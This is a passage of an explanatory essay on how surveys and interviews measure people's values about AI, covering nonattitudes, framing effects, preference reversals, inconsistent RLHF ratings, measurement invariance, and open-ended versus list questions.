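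A later paper, *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, used interviews from the same surveys to reject the conclusion that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes. It argues that a person can have an attitude and still answer differently from one interview to the next. Someone who leans slightly towards privacy, for example, might favour performance after a slow app has annoyed them. Under the simple model, this person would count as having no opinion. The 70% figure is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of people with no opinion, which could be much lower.

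### Answers worked out on the spot

Most people presumably care about safety and privacy, even if voters in the 1950s may have had no view on who should run power stations. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Knowing What You Want* (1988), discuss people who care about an issue but have trouble working out what they want. They describe three problems that questions can then cause. A confusing question produces random error, and a question that hints at a "correct" answer produces systematic error. A question can also make people sound more certain than they are, because it suggests they ought to have a clear opinion.

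In a survey of AI values, a respondent may not understand why collecting less data would make a system less accurate. A sentence about protecting patients may make safety seem like the decent answer. Someone with only a vague feeling about transparency still has to choose a point on the scale, and the researcher records that choice in the same way as a firm opinion.

In *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asks what values researchers can expect to find in people's heads. It opens with two real survey questions. The first asks whether people are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. The second asks them to recall the last time in the past month that they tired easily, and to say how much they would have paid to avoid it that one time. Most people can probably answer the first question from memory, but few have ever put a price on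 avoiding tiredness.

Fischhoff places researchers' assumptions about people's values on a spectrum. At one end, people have a ready answer to any question, and the researcher only has to ask it clearly. At the other end, people have only basic values, such as staying healthy and not wasting money, and must work out an answer to anything more specific. Survey researchers, economists and decision theorists start from different points on this spectrum, so they run different risks of reading too much or too little into what people say. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (2006) makes the case for the second end on the grounds that nobody can know what they want in every possible situation.

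The more useful a question about AI values is to developers, the more likely people are to construct their answers on the spot. Most people already have an opinion on whether safety is important. Trade-off questions like those in the 2022 survey give developers more guidance, but few respondents will have considered, say, whether a bank should put privacy ahead of fairness.

### Preference reversals and framing

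Experiments on choice provide the main evidence that people construct preferences. Paul Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, introduces the idea with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the third umpire's view best describes how people choose between important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, such as jobs or surgical treatments.

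In a preference reversal, people favour one option when researchers ask in one way and the other option when they ask in another. Slovic and his colleague Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated this on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Each participant considered two bets:

- The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

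Both bets pay 9 chips on average. Participants chose them about equally often. They then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and about 88% asked more for the long shot. Even among those who chose the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

Slovic attributes this to what people focus on in each task. A price is an amount of money, so people start from the largest amount they could win, 79 chips, and don't reduce it enough for the poor odds. When they choose, they pay more attention to the odds. When a later experiment replaced some of the money prizes with cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%, as this explanation predicts.

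The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They listed 13 possible flaws in the psychologists' work and designed experiments to remove them, but the reversals remained. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent. So people can learn to be consistent, but someone who answers a survey question once has no chance to.

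Framing changes how options are described without changing the options themselves. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Rationality of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1980) told students that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and offered two programmes to fight it. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of these students, 76% chose the first programme. Other students read the same options described in terms of deaths, so that 400 people would die under the first programme, and only 13% of them chose it.

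A result on road safety is closer to surveys of AI values. Slovic describes an experiment by Tversky, Sattath and Slovic in which 67% of respondents chose a safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other respondents saw the same two programmes with one number missing, such as the cost of the first, and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers imply that, at the original figures, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

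The researchers concluded that people give extra weight to the more important consideration when they choose, partly because such a choice is easy to justify. If so, asking people whether safety or performance should come first may favour safety. Asking how much accuracy they would give up for a given reduction in harm could produce a different answer. Respondents who gave both answers wouldn't necessarily be confused or dishonest, and neither answer is obviously the true one.

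### What may be stable

People may still have values before they answer. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argue that people have strong values about nature but don't store them as amounts of money. In an experiment they cite, people judged how serious a loss to society one death was from each of 34 causes, such as alcohol or a nuclear accident. One group compared each death with a loss of $1,000,000, and another with a loss of $10,000.

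Both groups gave almost the same multiples. They rated an alcohol-related death at 0.91 times the larger sum and 0.89 times the smaller one, which implies a cost of $910,000 in one group and $8,900 in the other. The dollar values were meaningless because people had no fixed view of what any of the deaths was worth in dollars. But they had consistent views about which deaths were more serious, and the two groups' ratings of the 34 causes had a correlation of 0.94.

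Gregory and colleagues conclude that people who design such surveys should help respondents build a defensible answer, because respondents don't already have a finished one. For surveys of AI values, the experiment gives some reason to trust the order of priorities more than the numbers attached to it. But the casino and road safety experiments show that changing the method can reverse the order too, especially when each option is better in a different respect.

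### Evidence from AI research

AI researchers have mostly ignored this literature. Of the 94 alignment papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed, 90% treated values as measurable, meaning convertible into data with almost no loss of precision. Yet most didn't define values. The measurability figure is firmer than the one for definitions, because the coders agreed on measurability 89% of the time. The review drew its papers from the literature citing four well-known works on training models with human feedback, so it covers that field better than it covers surveys. Survey designers usually do explain each value to respondents.

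Two studies have tested whether people's answers are stable enough to measure. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Researchers use such choices to teach AI systems how people think hospitals should allocate scarce treatment. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and the team varied the patients' positions and the order of the facts to make the repetition harder to notice.

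In one difficult case, patient A would gain 25 years of life and patient B 20, but B had waited longer for a kidney and would be able to work more hours afterwards. Participants chose A about 63% of the time. On average, they departed from their own more frequent choice about 14% of the time in this case, and 10% to 18% of the time in controversial cases across the two experiments. In the second experiment, they did so 1% of the time or less in cases where nearly everyone agreed.

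Misclicks don't explain these changes, because participants in the second experiment had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Participants were also far more consistent than if they had been guessing. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 20 showings in that experiment would depart from their own more frequent choice about 41% of the time. People were less stable in cases they found difficult, which suggests that many of them saw the patients' claims as nearly equal.

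The experiments were small, with 30 people in the first and 82 in the second, and nobody has shown that the percentages apply to other moral questions. But the difference between easy and hard cases is large enough to take seriously. Answers were least reliable where people disagreed, which is where a survey would be most useful.

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines ratings that developers can use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot on people's judgments of its replies. The paper sorts those judgments into four categories and proposes ways to tell them apart. In the examples below, one person rated the same exchange on a 100-point scale on different occasions.

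| Category | What lies behind the answer | How to test for it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | Repeat the same question later | A chatbot's reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot | Change the wording but keep the meaning | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | Carelessness, a misunderstanding or a flawed question | Change the order of the options, and check whether groups understand the terms alike | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 |
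| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not a settled one | Check that it holds over time and across wordings, fits related answers and predicts behaviour | A chatbot's agreement that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 |

The researchers would treat each category differently. They would drop non-attitudes or give them less weight. For artifacts, they would fix the questions or screen the raters that produce them. They would interpret constructed preferences cautiously and write better questions. They accept that someone who picks one option in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can reasonably use.

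In one dataset, researchers found 44 cases in which a person gave identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart. They classed 57% as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as artifacts and 2% as genuine but unsettled views. These percentages describe only the unstable ratings. They also depend on how the researchers judged the content, since they counted unstable ratings of greetings as non-attitudes and usually counted those of contested topics as constructed preferences. A person with no opinion about a chatbot's greeting may still have a firm view about privacy.

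Another dataset, PluriHarms, is more relevant to values because raters judged how harmful requests to an AI system were. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Gaps this large were unusual. When two requests had the same meaning, people rated them within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

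Ghafouri and colleagues then removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, which flipped the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The verdicts changed because inconsistent raters were more lenient. The less consistent half of raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half.

This shows that the choice of raters can change the result, but the new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Removing some raters at random would also flip a few close verdicts. A person who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent because the scale leaves no room for large differences, so some of the consistent raters may just be severe. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve models trained on the ratings.

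### When wavering cancels out

Supporters of large surveys can fairly reply that Boerstler and colleagues measured how often individuals changed their answers, whereas surveys usually report totals. If 10 people in 100 switch from privacy to performance between two surveys and another 10 switch the other way, the totals stay the same. On a rating scale, some people will also answer a step too high and others a step too low, but in a large sample these errors nearly cancel out.

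Errors cancel out only if they are equally likely in each direction. Framing shifts people's answers in the same direction because everyone reads the same words. In the disease experiment, a larger sample would have produced a more precise estimate of the same 63-point difference. Errors also fail to cancel out near the end of a scale. Someone who considers safety extremely important can mistakenly rate it too low but not too high.

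Random answers to a question with two options don't cancel out either. They pull the result towards 50%. If a share p of the people with a view favour safety, and a share r of all respondents answer at random, the share who choose safety in the survey is

(1 − r) × p + r/2

Suppose that 80% of people with a view favour safety and 30% of respondents answer at random. The survey shows 0.7 × 80% + 15%, or 71%, favouring safety. In another group with the same views, only 10% answer at random, and the survey shows 0.9 × 80% + 5%, or 77%. The researchers report a gap of six points between the groups, although their values are the same.

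With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about four points, so this false gap would count as statistically significant. Random answers can also hide a real gap. If only 73% of people with a view in the second group favoured safety, both groups would show 71%. As long as the random answers are evenly split, a majority remains a majority, so this noise distorts comparisons between groups more than claims about what most people prefer.

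Whether groups differ in how consistently they answer depends on which groups are compared. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted how inconsistent they were. This makes it less likely that random answers explain the gaps between women and men, or between liberals and conservatives.

Comparisons between experts and the public are more vulnerable to this problem. Converse estimated from voting records that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would take the same side after two years, compared with 13 in 20 members of the public. AI practitioners, who deal with these questions at work, may likewise have steadier views than other people. The groups in the 2022 survey also seem to have differed in attention, since Jakesch and colleagues removed 31% of the public sample and 20% of the practitioners, mostly or entirely for failing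 attention checks.

But random answers can't explain everything in that survey. A person who picks five of 12 values at random has a 42% chance of picking any given one, so random answers spread the picks more evenly across the values. If the public had answered more randomly than practitioners, its picks should have been more evenly spread than theirs. The public's picks were less evenly spread, so random answers may have made the groups look more alike than they are.

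### How far wording moves public opinion on AI

Real polls show that wording affects people's answers, but only up to a point. In November 2026, Max Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, written for the website Our World in Data, compared five American surveys about AI. All five used probability samples, and each worded its question differently.

Pew asked whether the growing use of AI made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The middle answer, "equally both", drew 37%, while 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by almost six to one in Pew's survey and by less than two to one in Quinnipiac's. Some of this difference may come from the dates of the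 surveys or from Quinnipiac's telephone interviews, but much of it probably comes from the questions.

In all five surveys, however, more people were negative than positive about AI. This is hard to explain if most Americans have no opinion, because random answers would bring the two sides closer to equal. It is also hard to attribute to one loaded phrase, because the pollsters worded their questions differently. Roser, who was initially wary of how much wording can affect polls, was surprised by how consistent the overall result was.

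The comparison supports trusting large surveys on the general direction of opinion, but not on any single percentage. It gives less reason to trust them on value priorities. People find it easier to say whether AI is good or bad overall than whether a bank's software should put privacy ahead of fairness, and they have had more reason to think about it. Opinion in most of these surveys was also so lopsided that even a large shift would not have changed which view was more common. When the public splits almost evenly, as it did between performance and fairness in 2022, a small change in wording could put either value first.

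### What would settle the matter

The disagreement is partly about facts that researchers could check within one survey of AI values. They could start by asking some people the same trade-off question again a few weeks later. In the example above, 85% of the first group and 95% of the second would repeat their answers. If r is the share of a group that answers at random, the share that repeats its answers is 1 − r/2, so the researchers could work out that r was 30% in the first group and 10% in the second. They could then correct both results to 80%, which would remove the false gap.

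The correction assumes that nobody changes their mind and that everyone who switches answers is guessing. Neither is quite true, so it would give a range rather than an exact answer. For instance, people repeated about 79% of their choices in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, so the formula would put random answers at 42%. But near-ties between values probably explain some of the switching. People also saw both versions in the same survey, so some may have remembered their first answer.

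Researchers could also write several equivalent versions of each question and assign them to respondents at random. They could then compare the effect of the wording with the gap between groups. If rewording a question moves support for privacy by 15 points while practitioners and the public differ by five, the answers depend more on the wording than on the group. If the five-point gap appears in every version, it is probably real, even though no single version gives the right level of support.

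Another easy test would be to offer "no opinion" to a random half of the respondents, which would show how many people answer only because they have to. Researchers could also ask some people which value should come first and others how much of one value they would give up for another, as in the road safety experiment. If safety came first both ways, it would be much harder to argue that the method had created the priority.

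The usual objection to such checks is their cost. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that even a small set of repeated questions would be informative, though nobody yet knows how small it could be. But two people who mean different things by "fairness" can each answer consistently, so repetition would not reveal that they had answered different questions.

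## The case for asking people what they mean and why

Some researchers argue that even if the answers are consistent, a ranking of value words is of little use to developers until people explain what they mean by the words, why they chose them and what they would add to the list.

Jakesch and colleagues acknowledge that their 2022 survey didn't explore how groups interpret the values differently, which other values people might have wanted to include, or why women, for example, gave higher ratings. They recommend adding interviews or focus groups. Respondents could explain each rating, but the published results cover only the ratings and choices.

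These gaps limit what a development team can do with the results. A team that learns people want fairness still doesn't know which kind. If the survey's list of values leaves out honesty, nobody can rank it first. And a team that doesn't know people's reasons can only guess what they would want from a system the survey didn't describe.

### One word, several meanings

In the 2022 survey, a fair system had to treat everyone equally and work equally well for people of any race, gender, sexual orientation or ability. These requirements can conflict. Suppose a disease causes different symptoms in women and men, and a clinic's system applies the same rule to both. The system treats everyone identically but may miss more cases in women. A separate rule for women would catch more of those cases but would treat patients differently. Respondents might disagree about which approach is fair.

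The survey's pilots couldn't rule this out, because two people can both feel sure they understand an explanation and still take it differently.

The technical name for the missing condition is measurement invariance, which means that a question measures the same thing in every group that researchers compare. A simple model of an answer shows why it matters:

rating = a + b × concern + error

Here "concern" is what the researcher wants to measure, such as how much a person minds if an AI system works worse for some groups. The number *b* is how strongly that concern affects the rating, and *a* is the rating that someone without the concern would give. If *b* is the same in two groups, researchers can compare how the concern varies with age or education within each group. To compare the groups' average ratings, they also need *a* to be the same.

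Suppose two groups have the same average concern about unequal performance, 2, and b is 1 in both. In the first group a is 1, so the average rating is 3. People in the second group also take "fair" to mean that hard work pays off, which most of them favour, so a is 1.5 and their average rating is 3.5. The researcher wrongly reports that the second group cares more about unequal performance.

Researchers can check for this problem by asking several questions about each value. If the second group gives higher ratings to the word "fairness" but not to the statement "the system should make equally few mistakes about women and men", the word probably means something different to them. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) applies this kind of test to trust in scientists. For each quality, such as honesty, qualifications or openness, it checks whether the questions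 work the same way across countries and identifies the countries where they don't.

Nobody can run this test on the 2022 ratings, because each respondent rated each value only once. So differences in what people meant by a value could explain part of any gap between groups. For instance, liberals may have rated fairness higher than conservatives did because they thought of protection for disadvantaged groups, while conservatives thought of equal rules. Such differences are less likely to explain why women rated all seven values higher than men did, because women would have to understand all seven words differently from men, each in a way that raised their ratings.

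The problem is probably worse in comparisons between countries. Carroll and colleagues treated justice and fairness as a single principle in all four countries they studied, although the guidelines behind that principle use 16 different terms, from "consistency" and "diversity" to "redress". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale mention a study of AI in education in which people in Nigeria, Germany and Japan all valued accessibility. A survey that listed "accessibility" would have shown them agreeing, but the Nigerian participants took it to mean the quality of the system's output, while the German and Japanese participants took it to mean adapting to the individual student.

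### What 1,500 people asked for in their own words

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied what people want when they have no list in front of them. They used written answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, who imagined they were instructing a chatbot and wrote two to five sentences about the traits it should always show and the behaviour they didn't want to see. The answers came from a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, describe as still skewed towards white, Western and educated people.

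One researcher read all the answers and coded them using 51 categories, most adapted from Schwartz's theory of values. For each category, she noted whether the person wanted the value, opposed it or had mixed feelings.

| What people asked for | Share | What some of them meant |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% | accurate facts, reliable sources, all sides of an issue |
| Help and kindness | 23% | a friendly tone, patience, emotional support |
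| Usefulness | 22% | finding information, solving problems |
| Politeness | 22% | respect, no harsh language or slang |
| Protection from danger | 21% | no help for terrorists, no misinformation, care for users in distress |
| Being easy to understand | 19% | plain language, short answers, openness about sources |
| Careful thinking | 18% | admitting uncertainty, asking the user to clarify |
| Equality and social justice | 12% | no racism or sexism, active support for equality |
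| Privacy | 2% | protecting the user's personal information |

Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of people requested, and it wasn't among the 12 values in the 2022 survey. The closest was performance, which included accurate results. Leaving out truthfulness is reasonable in a survey about software that predicts loan repayments, but it would be a serious omission in one about chatbots.

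Most people who asked for truth just used words such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who said more had different ideas of what makes an answer true. Some wanted the chatbot to set out every side so they could make up their own minds. Others wanted claims backed by experts or reputable sources, and a smaller group mentioned processes such as peer review. A few wanted the facts even if they were unpopular, and objected to political correctness or censorship.

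A single chatbot reply can't always satisfy all of these people. If a user asks whether a vaccine is safe, a chatbot that follows expert consensus will give a verdict, while one that gives every side equal space will make the question look more open than experts think it is. In a random sample of 50 of the participants' conversations with chatbots, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found someone who had asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and considered the factually correct replies propaganda. A chatbot could become more accurate by the usual standards and still not give this person what they would call the truth.

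The answers show that people mean different things by truth, but the study doesn't report how many people held each idea, so it's unclear how widespread the conflict is. Someone who writes only "be accurate" might be happy with expert consensus, a balanced summary or either.

On other subjects people disagreed. About 15% mentioned whether a chatbot should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to, 33% didn't and 10% had mixed feelings. Another 11% mentioned guardrails, the rules that stop a chatbot from producing certain content. Most of these people wanted guardrails, but 23% opposed them, often because they saw them as censorship. An importance scale that starts at "not important" can't capture this opposition, because people who dislike a trait would choose the same answer as people who don't care about it. Schwartz's original scale avoided this problem by including an option for values the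 respondent opposes.

Many people also distinguished between what the chatbot should do by default and what it should do if a user asks. One person wanted it to sound human only if a user asked for that. Others named things it should never do, such as recommend something illegal. Someone who ranked "human-likeness" low and "user choice" high might also want a chatbot that sounds human only on request, but a developer couldn't tell that from the ranking.

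Kirk and colleagues also had the same participants rate a list of traits, with an "Other" box for anything missing, which 332 people filled in. Many repeated traits already on the list, but one wrote, "I FIND THIS A WORRYING TECHNOLOGY". A ranking of desirable traits can't record a person's doubt that the system should exist.

### How reliably people can code the answers

Free answers have to go through a reader before anyone can count them, and readers disagree. A second coder independently coded a tenth of the answers for Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale. The average agreement between the two, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.49. This statistic corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

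κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 if the coders always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict. For a value that each coder finds in 23% of answers, chance agreement is 0.23² + 0.77², or about 65%. A κ of 0.49 then corresponds to agreement on about 82% of answers, but in most of those neither coder found the value. Out of 1,000 answers, each coder would mark 230, and both would mark only about 140 of the same ones.

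The coders disagreed notably about the category for help and kindness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale think each coder interpreted it consistently, but differently from the other. The word "helpful" probably contributed to the disagreement, because respondents who used it appear under both kindness and usefulness. A person who asks for a helpful chatbot may want sympathy or a working spreadsheet formula. So even with a written codebook, the two coders ran into the same problem as survey respondents who read a value word differently. Other researchers can reread written answers to check an interpretation, which they can't do with a ticked box.

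The order of the values is more reliable than the percentages. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also had a language model code all the answers, and nine of its ten most frequent values matched the first coder's. But the model assigned values more freely, so its counts were higher. The check also wasn't fully independent, because the first coder saw the model's results before finishing her own coding.

### Why so few people mentioned privacy

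Only 30 of the 1,500 people (2%) asked for privacy, while over 60% of the public sample in the 2022 survey put it among their top five values. The two studies differ in too many ways for this gap to show that the list created most of the apparent concern, or that open questions miss what people care about.

Part of the gap comes from the difference in format. Respondents in 2022 picked five of 12 values, so the average value's share was 42%. In the written answers, the coder found an average of about 2.8 requested values per person. If these were spread evenly over the 51 categories, each value's share would be about 5%. The difference in format would therefore make a typical value's share about eight times higher in the 2022 survey. Privacy's share was about 30 times higher, so a factor of roughly four remains unexplained. This estimate is crude because it depends on how finely the researchers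 divided the categories.

Reminders probably explain some of the rest. Ferrario and Stantcheva point out in *Eliciting People's First-Order Concerns* that open questions avoid prompting people to think of options that weren't on their minds. Kirk and colleagues' data suggest how strong this effect can be, since the same people answered both kinds of question about the same kind of system. On average, they rated the importance of factual answers between 86 and 89 out of 100, yet only about half asked for truthfulness in their own words. If so many people fail to mention the most popular value, even more may fail to mention a less obvious one. They may also leave out things they take for granted.

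The surveys also asked different questions. Jakesch and colleagues asked which "ethical values" matter most for AI systems in general, and privacy is a standard answer. Kirk and colleagues asked about a chatbot's characteristics, personality traits and features. Privacy depends largely on what a company does with people's data, so it may not occur to someone who is describing a personality. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans’ Issue Priorities*, show that the wording of an open question also affects the answers. Few Americans named global warming or the environment when pollsters asked for the most important problem facing the country, but a new version of the question revealed more concern about both.

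The difference in samples, one American and the other international, may also have contributed. The evidence isn't enough to tell how much each cause mattered. But privacy also ranked first in Carroll and colleagues' choice experiment. It is therefore likely that people value privacy when someone brings it up, but that few think of it when they describe how a chatbot should behave.

Which result is more useful depends on the decision. A company that wants to know what users will complain about should pay attention to what they bring up themselves. *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer, 1991) tested open questions in an experiment and found that, on balance, the answers reflect people's important concerns. But a company deciding whether it may sell users' data would be wrong to assume they agree to it because they didn't bring it up.

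An experiment could separate the causes by asking about one system, such as a chatbot, and randomly assigning people either to choose three values from a list or to name three in their own words. Any difference between the groups in the share naming privacy would then come from the list. The election experiment that Pew Research Center describes did this for political issues, but nobody seems to have done it for AI values.

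### How practitioners explain their decisions

Even if everyone understood a value the same way, people could choose it for different reasons. One engineer may put privacy ahead of performance because the law requires it, another because customers would otherwise leave, and a third because people have a right to control their data. All three would give the same answer in a survey. If the law changed, the first engineer might switch to performance while the third would not.

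Roberts and Zarrin (2025), in *From Values to Frameworks*, set out to learn the reasoning behind answers like those in the 2022 survey. They held 30-minute interviews with 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with little human supervision. Each interview covered three situations that became harder as the conversation went on:

- A sales agent uses pressure and exaggeration to win customers. Its tactics are legal and resemble those of successful human sellers, but complaints are rising.
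- A scheduling agent gives more work to people who accept irregular hours, which favours men, younger workers and people without children. Employers then use the results to decide on bonuses and promotions.
- A purchasing agent moves a company's orders to suppliers with lower emissions. Costs go up, and the company thinks the change is a bug.

Roberts and Zarrin designed the situations so that several of the 12 values from the 2022 survey would conflict. They expected practitioners to weigh those values against each other, but most rarely did, even though the interviewer's script mentioned the 12 values at the start. Many talked about legal standards, company policy or business practice instead.

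The researchers sorted the answers into three ways of reasoning. Customer-centred answers stressed the law, business results and the customer's freedom to decide. One software engineer compared an AI agent to a note-taking program and asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" Design-centred answers focused on safeguards, feedback and human review. For example, an engineer might let the agent make suggestions but leave the final decision to a person. Ethics-centred answers, such as one product manager's "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong," appealed to moral duties beyond the law.

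Most participants relied mainly on one way of reasoning. The product manager just quoted gave ethics-centred answers in eight of the ten parts of the interview. Another product manager usually took the customer's side and made an ethical argument in only one part, when it also served the company's long-term interests. A survey that recorded only the second manager's choice in that part would have missed this condition.

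The interviews suggest that a practitioner's ranking of values may poorly predict how they decide at work, where other considerations come to mind first. They don't show that practitioners lack the values they picked in 2022. Someone who says "we have to follow anti-discrimination law" may care deeply about fairness and consider the law the best way to protect it. In customer-centred answers, practitioners also often defended the customer's right to choose, which is close to autonomy, one of the 12 values.

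The interviewer's questions may also have encouraged some of these answers. In the sales scenario, the script includes a colleague who argues that customers should choose the tactics as long as they are legal. Participants who then talked about customers and legality may have been responding to that colleague. Wording can affect answers in interviews just as it does in surveys, and 11 people are too few to test different versions.

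Sorting the answers also required judgment. Roberts and Zarrin acknowledge that some answers could fit more than one category, that the researcher's leaning towards values-based ethics may have influenced the analysis, and that they didn't check whether a second coder would agree. They quote one engineering manager to illustrate design-centred reasoning and later say that this manager remained customer-focused. Both may be true, since people mix their reasons, but the example shows that the labels fit loosely.

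### Assumptions in the questions

Interviews before a survey can reveal problems that its designers can't see, but few AI researchers seem to do them. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, reviewed 44 papers that used surveys to study people's views of AI. The median sample was 607 people, and 14 papers claimed representative samples, but 38 didn't report testing their questions or other materials before collecting data. The papers contained 58 mainly quantitative studies, and researchers added interviews, focus groups or similar work to only nine of them.

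Some researchers may have tested their questions without reporting it, so fewer than 38 papers may have skipped this step. The review also covered only academic work, mostly from a two-year period, and left out professional pollsters such as Pew. It still suggests that AI researchers put more effort into recruiting many people than into finding out how those people understand the questions.

Tahaei and colleagues argue that researchers' assumptions, especially Western ones, enter a survey through its questions. Researchers decide which values to list, what each one means and which might conflict. Eleven of the 44 papers had no author based in the countries they studied, so the researchers may not have noticed when a question made little sense there.

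The reviewers ran into this themselves in a pilot survey of 282 people in six countries, which asked participants to write down a story they had heard about the benefits or risks of AI. While checking the questions, they learned that people in Japan could take "story" to mean either a factual event or gossip. The survey was only in English, but they still received answers in other languages.

Such mistakes can distort a minority's results even when the sample is large. Tahaei and colleagues cite British health surveys that aimed to represent the whole country. One put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1% and another at 6%, while the results for the white European majority didn't differ in this way. The cause could have been the questions, the translation or the choice of participants. A reader who looked only at the national figures wouldn't have known that anything was wrong.

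The same question may mean different things to people in Chile and Britain, but if researchers adapt the questions to each culture, they can't easily compare the answers. A reasonable compromise is to ask some identical questions everywhere, test whether they measure the same thing in each place, and add local questions to cover what the shared ones miss.

### Stories instead of direct questions

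Some values may be hard to express in a direct answer, even to an open-ended question. *In Search of Value Literacy* (Satterfield, 2001) argues that neutral questions are poorly suited to some environmental values, particularly ethical ones. People may feel strongly that destroying a forest is wrong but have little to say when an interviewer asks how important the forest is to them or how much they would pay to save it.

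Satterfield gave participants stories, images and other tasks with some emotional content, then coded what they said. These tasks helped people express a broader range of values unrelated to cost or usefulness. They worked best when they were subtle and avoided controversy.

For AI, dignity is a plausible candidate for this approach. Few people can readily say how much dignity matters in a medical AI system. They might say more about a patient who learns of a serious diagnosis from an automated message while waiting for a bus. Some would object to the lack of privacy, some to the lack of a human being, and some would be glad to have the news quickly. Researchers could use their answers to decide which values to put on the list and how to describe them.

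A story like this may also push people towards an answer. A sad story about an automated diagnosis would probably produce more concern about dignity than one about a patient whose life the system saved. Satterfield's finding that subtle tasks worked best is a partial defence of the method. But stories are better for finding out which values people might hold than for measuring how many people hold them, and Satterfield suggests combining stories with surveys.

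### Small samples and invented reasons

Supporters of large surveys have a strong objection to much of this research, because its samples are small. Even if the 11 practitioners had been a random sample, the margin of error on a share near 50% would be about 30 percentage points. There would also be a 31% chance that the sample included nobody who held a view shared by 10% of practitioners.

The 1,500 written answers avoid that problem but have others. People wrote about 40 words on average, and the median time for the whole survey was 13 minutes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale warn that differences between groups in these answers may disappear when researchers ask about each value directly. For example, people with graduate degrees were about 11 percentage points more likely to ask for truthfulness. The difference could reflect a real priority, or just what comes to mind for people who have spent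 years in universities.

A deeper objection is that people may not know why they chose an answer. They may react quickly and then look for a respectable reason. If so, asking "why?" would add a second constructed answer to the first, and researchers might trust the second more because it sounds thoughtful.

Kirk and colleagues' data offer some support for this worry. After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite chatbot had done on several traits, and how much each trait had influenced their choice. For most traits, the two sets of ratings were closely related. But both were only weakly related to what the same people had said was important before the conversations. One explanation is that people noticed what the chatbot had done well and then gave that as their reason for choosing it.

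Kirk and colleagues mention less troubling explanations. Someone may care about safety but talk only about recipes, so safety never comes up, or none of the replies may have met the person's standards. The data can't show which explanation is right, but they show that a stated reason is weak evidence of what will influence someone's next choice.

Reasons that people invent after the fact can still be useful. A hospital that has to justify its software to patients needs reasons that people accept, whether or not those reasons caused anyone's first reaction. The objection that people invent reasons also applies less when they explain what they mean than when they explain why. A person may not know why fairness came to mind but can usually say whether it requires the same rule for women and men.

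### A design that could satisfy both sides

A combined study could use interviews to find out what people might mean and a large survey to count how many people hold each meaning. Researchers would first interview about 30 people from each group they want to compare, and the interviews would include some story tasks. If the participants were chosen at random, a view that 10% of a group holds would have a 96% chance of coming up at least once. Software that conducts interviews could make it affordable to interview more people.

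The researchers would then turn what they heard into survey questions. For fairness, they might write one statement about using the same rule for everyone, one about being equally accurate for all groups and one about making up for past disadvantage. Before the main survey, they would ask a few more people to restate each question in their own words. Several statements for each value would also let them test measurement invariance.

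In the survey, a random half of respondents would first write what they want from the system in their own words, and everyone would then choose from the list. Comparing the written answers with the same people's later choices would show which values they thought of only when reminded. Comparing the choices of the two halves would show whether writing an answer first changes what people choose. Everyone who chose fairness would then pick the statement closest to what they meant by it, or write their own. Two coders would independently categorize the written answers and report how often they agreed.

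An invented result for 400 members of the public and 400 practitioners shows what this would add:

| | Public | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Chose fairness | 60% | 60% |
| – and meant the same rule for everyone | 40% | 15% |
| – and meant equal accuracy for all groups | 15% | 40% |
| – and meant something else | 5% | 5% |

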